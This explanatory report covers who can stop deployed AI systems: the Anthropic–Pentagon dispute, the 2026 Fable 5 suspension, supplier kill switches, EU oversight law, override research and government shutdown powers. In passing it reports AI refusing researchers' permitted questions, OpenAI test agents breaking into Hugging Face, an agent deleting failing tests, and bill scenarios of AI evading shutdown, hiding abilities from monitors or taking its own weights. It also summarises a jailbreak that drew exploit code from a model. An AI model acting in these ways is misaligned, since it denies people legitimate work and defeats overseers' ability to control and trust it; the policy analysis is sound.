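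Defence users accessed Claude through partner companies, under a looser usage policy than commercial users. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept these two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

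On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.

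Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also led the negotiations, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leadership would do so.

Anthropic answered with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He says the company only delivers the model to the department or its main contractor. It cannot see users' prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy once others are running it. The weights do not change on their own. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it. A monitoring program records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the program cannot block anything.

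The government submitted nothing to rebut this. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They wrote that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for permission each time it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He described this as an approval role in military operations. These calls would have been the closest thing to live control in the dispute, but a refusal would not have stopped the model, because the limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

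On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the first statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

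Under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors, but objected to the use of a law against hostile saboteurs over a disagreement about safety terms. The government replied that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion, according to *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026).

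On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority focused on how Anthropic designs Claude, not on remote access. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considers authorised. The decision was based on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

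The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) names two pieces of evidence behind this: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin's order describes what appear to be the same two incidents as much less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered the refusals while using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude but took no action, and the chief executive later confirmed that the company had no objection.

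The two rulings are compatible on who could control what. Anthropic had no control point in the deployed system, but before delivery it decided what the model would tend to refuse. A trained refusal is not an intervention, because nobody acts at the time, but it still limits the customer. The government's worry about updates is better founded than its original one, because the department can test new weights but cannot tell from reading them what the model will do. Lin answered that this is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than others.

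Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, the September ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems.

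### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's position was very different with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the Department of Commerce issued the order. Its legal basis was export control, the power to restrict what foreigners may receive.

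The order required Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to both models, but not Americans'. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users worldwide, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, including weaker ones of its own, and found that they could do the same. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models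 it compared, including competitors' models that outsiders can test.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers of Anthropic's own services regained access on 1 July. Those who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

A product that relied on Fable 5 alone lost its model without warning. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a provider that had prepared for this could switch its product to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably do far more damage.

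The model also behaved differently after its return. Anthropic had added a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and users receive a notice. A programming tool built on Fable 5 might therefore get its answers from two different models within one task. Its provider could test for this and adapt, but could not remove the filter.

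Security executives interviewed by ITPro recommend that companies list the models they use and the processes that depend on them, and prepare alternatives for the most important ones. A second model from the same supplier would have been enough in June, when only two models disappeared, but it doesn't help if the supplier suspends the company's whole account. A second supplier in the same country doesn't help if the government there acts against both suppliers.

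### Should a supplier be able to stop its model everywhere?

The case for a universal power to stop a model can be set out in five premises:

1. Any model may turn out, after its release, to have a dangerous ability or weakness that testing missed.
2. Every product built on the model has the same weights, and so may have the same problem.
3. Thousands of providers and deployers will not all stop their products in time.
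4. The supplier can stop all of them with a single action.
5. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm the stops cause, including mistaken ones.

If all five hold, suppliers should keep such a power. The first two are hard to dispute. Anthropic itself writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The third has some support from a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. This figure concerns ordinary readiness, and some of those organisations might still manage a shutdown in an emergency.

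The fourth premise is true only of models the supplier hosts, which included Fable 5 but not the copies of Claude in defence systems. To make it true everywhere, suppliers would have to either stop letting anyone else run their weights or build a remote off switch into every copy. Such a switch would carry the same risk of a stolen key as an off switch in a chip.

Some critics dispute the fifth premise because customers depend on the models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt workflows overnight and cause economic harm if someone triggered it too readily. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. If the contract excludes liability, the supplier that decides on a shutdown also has less reason to avoid a mistaken one, because its customers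 pay for most of the damage.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, makes a related complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. His objection applies more to usage limits than to an emergency stop, because a supplier could accept every lawful use and still keep the ability to withdraw a defective model.

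Supplier-controlled switches raise a sovereignty objection, because a government with authority over the supplier can use them too. In June, an order from Washington cut off access to Fable 5 for a hospital in Lyon as well as for a suspected hacker. Removing the switch would not solve the problem, since the supplier can always turn off its own servers and has to obey its government. A foreign customer can therefore protect itself only by running the weights under its own control. The US defence department has that protection with Claude, since nobody at Anthropic can turn off its copy, and other governments have the same reason to want it.

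Shutting down some systems can itself cause harm. If an emergency call centre uses a model to translate, shutting it down immediately because of a serious security flaw could lead to deaths. The supplier can reduce this risk by refusing new users first, or by moving critical services to an older model before it withdraws the new one. These measures take time, which an emergency may not allow. The supplier also needs to know which customers run critical services, but it may know only the intermediary software firm.

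The argument therefore supports a narrower power than the one in its conclusion. A supplier should be able to stop the models it hosts for the public, on grounds stated in advance in the contract, and should keep an older model available where it can. The third premise does not hold for a customer that runs its own copy, tests every new version and can shut the system down itself, and it seems better for that customer to control the shutdown. Many firms with their own copies are less capable, and the supplier could make their licences conditional on a tested shutdown procedure and a duty to use it when the supplier reports a dangerous fault. This is weaker than a control point because the firm might ignore the report, but it at least gives someone with access to the system a duty to act.

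## What users, operators and affected people may do

The people closest to a running system usually work for neither its supplier nor its provider. Suppose an employer uses the ranking tool on 300 applicants. A recruiter enters the requirements and asks for the best twenty. Her colleague in the personnel department watches the tool's results across all vacancies and can switch it off. An applicant who never sees the tool receives a rejection. The phrase "the human stays in control" could refer to any of these three people, who have very different powers.

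The recruiter is the user, who gives the system its task. The colleague is the operator, and the applicant is the affected person. One person can have two of these roles. Someone who asks an AI agent to book her a flight and then watches it work is both its user and its operator.

| Person | Can typically stop | Can typically change | Can typically contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (recruiter) | The task she started | The task, and what she does with the answer | A result, by asking the operator to look at it |
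| Operator (colleague) | The tool, for one vacancy or for all | Single results, and any settings the provider has opened to her | The tool's quality, by reporting faults to the provider |
| Affected person (applicant) | Nothing | Wrong data about herself, by asking the employer to correct it | The decision, before the employer, an authority or a court |

The applicant has the most to lose from a wrong ranking, but she cannot intervene in the system. Her rights are against the employer, and she can usually exercise them only after the decision.

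### What the AI Act requires for operators

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
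- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The operator disregards a ranking if she reads the applications herself, and reverses it if she puts a rejected applicant back on the list. Reversing the output does not recall a rejection letter that has already gone out. Similarly, if the stop button halts the tool after 140 of the 300 applications and the employer's software treats everyone without a score as rejected, the tool has not stopped in a safe state.

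The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this second check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, although a false match may do the most harm in these areas.

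Article 14 gives the operator abilities but does not guarantee time to use them or impose a duty to do so. Both depend on the deployer, here the employer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. It must also tell applicants that such a tool makes or helps make decisions about them.

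The Act does not specify how much support is "necessary" or limit how many cases one person may supervise, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An organisational chart can show that an operator has authority, but not that she has time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies nevertheless point to such a chart and assume that this is enough.

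Private users do not have the deployer duties in Article 26. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the definition of a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". A woman who has an agent book her holiday is therefore exempt.

Neither article applies yet, because the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 also covers them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU, attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

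### The right to human intervention

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has protected people in the EU from decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

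In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what counts as such a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

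The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the automated calculation of a score. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it, and Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, even if the affected person hasn't objected.

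The Court also pointed out that if only the bank made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The ruling does not make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. By the same reasoning, the ranking of applicants is merely advice if the recruiter reads every application and often invites people from the lower half. If she almost always rejects everyone below twentieth place, the ranking is probably the decision, even though she signs the letters.

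Human intervention under Article 22 is also narrower than intervention in the ISO/IEC sense, because it changes one person's result but not how the system operates. The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token signature is not enough.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text discussed in the Council in March appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). In late November, talks were still on hold pending the European Parliament's position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer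 Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree.

### Interrupting an agent or taking over from it

Consumers have no department monitoring an agent on their behalf, so their power to intervene depends largely on the interface. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems, including commercial products and research prototypes. It distinguishes between interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, which lets the user act in the agent's place, either in its working environment or on a single step of its plan.

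OpenAI's Operator ran a browser on OpenAI's servers, and the user could take control by moving the pointer over the browser's image. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in 2025, had a "take over" option in a menu. In Cocoa, a prototype for scientific research, a switch beside each step of the plan set whether the agent or the user would do it.

Neither kind of intervention determines what happens to an action already under way. Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how a user can safely undo what it has done. Suppose the agent has just pressed "pay" for a flight when the user presses stop. If it aborts before the airline's confirmation arrives, she doesn't know whether she has bought a ticket, but if it finishes the step, the purchase she wanted to stop goes through.

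A user who takes over the browser from an agent during a ticket purchase can check for a confirmation, but she may buy a second ticket if she presses "pay" again too soon. If she changes the travel date before handing control back and the agent does not reread the page, it may book a hotel for the old date.

Some products let users interrupt an agent and undo part of its work. In the 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the Escape key interrupted the agent and a rewind function restored files to an earlier saved state. Rewinding undid changes the agent had made with its editing tools, but did not restore files it had deleted or moved by running a command. It also could not take back anything the agent had already sent to another computer.

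Some agents also have a watch mode, which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent works in their email or on a financial website. Feng and colleagues warn that users may still be complacent or distracted while watching, and that frequent requests for supervision disrupt the work. They want regulators to require such controls, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or commercial reasons. Such a rule could guarantee that the controls exist and work, but not that people use them well.

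### How well people override

A good operator corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and $s$ the share of right outputs she spoils by overturning them. Her overrides raise overall accuracy only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,s$$

If a ranking tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a user who corrects half of its errors does more harm than good once she overturns more than about 2.6 per cent of its right answers. If the tool is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. More accurate systems are therefore harder to improve by overriding them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports telling participants something similar, that organisations use AI only where it is very good at its task, which makes its errors hard to detect. This calculation treats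 all errors as equally bad, but a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how often radiologists correct wrong suggestions and how often they overturn right ones. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced managed 82 and 46 per cent, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, and they overturned about 18 per cent of the right ones. At these rates, their overrides would improve on an AI's results only if it was wrong in more than 28 per cent of cases. For the least experienced, the threshold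 is about half.

More recent experiments with language models suggest that help with checking can make people better at recognising a model's correct answers without reliably helping them reject its wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

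*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. In the first, showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy where the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Judges often rely too little on algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a laboratory study in which such advice changed only 7 per cent of participants' predictions. In another, by Green and Chen in 2019, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. In a field study, judges overrode a tool for assessing defendants' risk 30 per cent of the time. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted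 to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Frequent overriding isn't necessarily bad, since a judge may have information the tool lacks. *Man and machine* notes that some judges outperform the algorithm, but they seem to be a minority. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

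These results do not easily apply to operators who supervise a ranking tool or a software agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real work is only beginning. People in an experiment have no backlog or manager, so they may do better or worse than people at work.

Ben Green, who co-authored the 2019 experiment, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for its errors onto frontline staff. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all,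 show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Green seems right that the organisation should bear the burden of proof, but his evidence is mainly about correcting single outputs. An operator can also suspend the whole system, which requires a different kind of knowledge. She may notice that the tool never shortlists anyone who has taken parental leave, even if she cannot tell which of 300 rankings are wrong.

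### Does an override button put the operator in control?

An operator who can override any output is arguably in control of the system, because they can stop any wrong output from taking effect.

Suppose the employer's operator handles four vacancies a day with 300 applicants each. In an eight-hour day, she has 24 seconds for each of the 1,200 rankings. Her screen shows a score but no reasons. She has to justify every override in writing, and her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies. The override button always works, but she uses it only about once a week.

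The override button works for any output, but she has no way of knowing when to press it, and pressing it often would put her at a disadvantage. Her lack of information arguably means that the tool fails ISO/IEC's first condition, because it does not represent its state well enough for her to control it. But even if an excellent display made the tool meet both conditions and count as controllable, she would still lack the time and standing to control it.

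*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two stricter tests: whether the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, and whether someone can trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The operator fails both, since the tool would reject almost the same people whatever she thought of them. Her position may also get worse with time. Xu (2026) notes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that working with automation can reduce people's awareness of the situation and erode their manual skills. When something goes wrong, her name is on the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

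The deployer could tell the user clearly that she may override the tool, train her on cases where it is known to be wrong, show her its confidence and reasons when she decides, and make sure that overriding does not count against her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends all four measures. The deployer could also reduce her workload.

The reply is right in principle, but reducing the workload is expensive. At five minutes per application, 1,200 applications take 100 hours, or more than twelve people working full time, which would use up most of the savings the employer hoped for. Training and better displays cost less, but the experiments give little reason to assume that they work. The employer could test them by adding known errors to the operator's queue and counting how many she catches.

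To save time, she could instead examine a random sample of 60 rankings a day, which takes five hours. If 5 per cent of the tool's rankings are wrong, she will find at most about three errors a day, while the other 57 or so errors take effect. She gives up control over individual decisions, but after a month she will have seen up to 60 errors, which will often be enough for her to recognise a pattern and suspend the tool.

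Some of the remaining errors can be found only through the people they affect. A rejected applicant may know at once that the tool overlooked her degree, while the operator would need minutes to discover this. Her complaint helps only if she knows that a tool was involved and if whoever reads the complaint has the time and authority to change the result. From December 2027, Article 26 will require the employer to tell her that a tool was involved.

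## When a government may order an AI system stopped

A regulator rarely has access to the AI systems it oversees, so it can usually stop one only by ordering a supplier, provider or deployer to do so. Few laws on AI allow such an order. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards, voluntary commitments and company policies on AI and found only seven with binding rules on stopping. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, target a system in operation. The others mostly let an authority suspend a service or order a company to end a breach.

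The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. The most detailed proposal for such a law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress had not enacted by early October.

| Law | Who may give the order | Condition | What the order can require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authorities | The system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
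| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | State agencies | A serious incident | Suspension, recall or reassessment | In force since March 2026 |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown | In force; the article dates from 2020 |
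| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Bill; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| California's SB 1047 | Nobody | None | Nothing; developers had to be able to shut models down | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### Powers already in force

Suppose the tool that ranks job applicants rejects almost everyone who has taken parental leave. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the national market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale, evaluates the tool. If the tool breaches the Act, the authority must give the provider at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and must act itself if the provider does nothing.

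Withdrawal only keeps the tool from new customers. A recall can also stop employers who already have the tool from using it, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system in use. If the Commission finds a national measure justified, every member state must restrict the tool.

This procedure suits a faulty product better than an emergency. The Act sets a deadline for the correction but not for the authority's decision. It also gives no authority the power to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Authorities also have less to enforce until December 2027, when most requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply.

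Article 93 lets the Commission act against a general-purpose model, and so against every product built on it. The article uses the word "request", but a supplier that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but cannot demand access to the model or order anything.

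Under Vietnam's law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can order a system suspended if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

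South Korea's law allows the government to order a shutdown before any harm occurs, however old the system is. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science ministry can only recommend that companies build such a function, so a company may receive an order it cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

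American authorities have stopped AI systems under laws written for other purposes. The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 is the best-known case. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with the models. The FTC also obtained a five-year ban on facial recognition in the shops of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

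These orders show that existing law can apply to a model as well as to the people using it. But the FTC had to rely on the companies' sworn statements that they had deleted everything, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a model remains.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

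The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company falls under it if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least 500 million dollars from the technology in the previous calendar year.

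The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The software firm behind the refund agent would almost certainly be too small to be covered, but the supplier of its model might be covered. A company that only publishes weights for download may fall outside the bill, depending on whether a download counts as "similar". The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and have to consider how companies make their weights available.

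Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. For cases of credible risk, the bill also tells the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or returning a service to an earlier version.

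An emergency order requires more than a credible risk. The Secretary must determine that one of four kinds of incident has already occurred:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this caused at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in economic damage.
- The technology concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
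- The technology pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these is much broader than its name suggests. If a company asks a programming agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program fails, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal, but nobody would want the government to intervene. The bill's examples of loss of control are more serious, such as a system obtaining its own weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them.

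In another respect, the list may be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the bill would cover the incident that prompted it. It probably would not have covered Fable 5, since a flaw in a model's safeguards is not one of the listed incidents.

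The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, for example through an inspection.

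The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Under the American rules, disobeying an order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million. At the maximum, a company with annual revenue of 500 million dollars would owe about two weeks' revenue for each day of disobedience. A company with revenue of 50 billion would owe about a seventh of a day's revenue, and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The EU's limit of 3 per cent would allow a fine of 1.5 billion dollars for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty.

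### Other American laws and proposals

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use this ability, taking into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability too. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, and its shutdown requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

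Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, which did not become law, covered companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the company, so this bill too would have given the company a duty to stop its system rather than giving the government the power to do so.

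The state laws that did pass mainly require reports. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both laws require the developer to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither lets that authority stop the model.

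A federal executive order signed in June 2026 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention stopping a system.

### What happened in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez also investigated how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set 80 aside to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 from the same reports. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. He settled disagreements between the models by a fixed procedure and decided the difficult cases himself.

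In 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was done does not count as stopping it. In 2016, for instance, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either the technology or the authority to stop it was missing. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that 80 per cent of the systems were unstoppable.

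He classifies 506 of those 632 incidents as lacking legal or institutional authority and the other 126 as lacking technology. Authority was missing in 92 per cent of the cases of economic harm, but in only 20 per cent of those of physical harm. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, authority was missing in 5 of 35 cases. The other 30 lacked a technical means of stopping the system, and most of them involved vehicles or robots, while only six involved software agents.

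The claim that law is usually the missing element rests on debatable classifications. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as legal gaps because no duty to remove them worked across borders. He acknowledges that someone who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would call many of these gaps technical.

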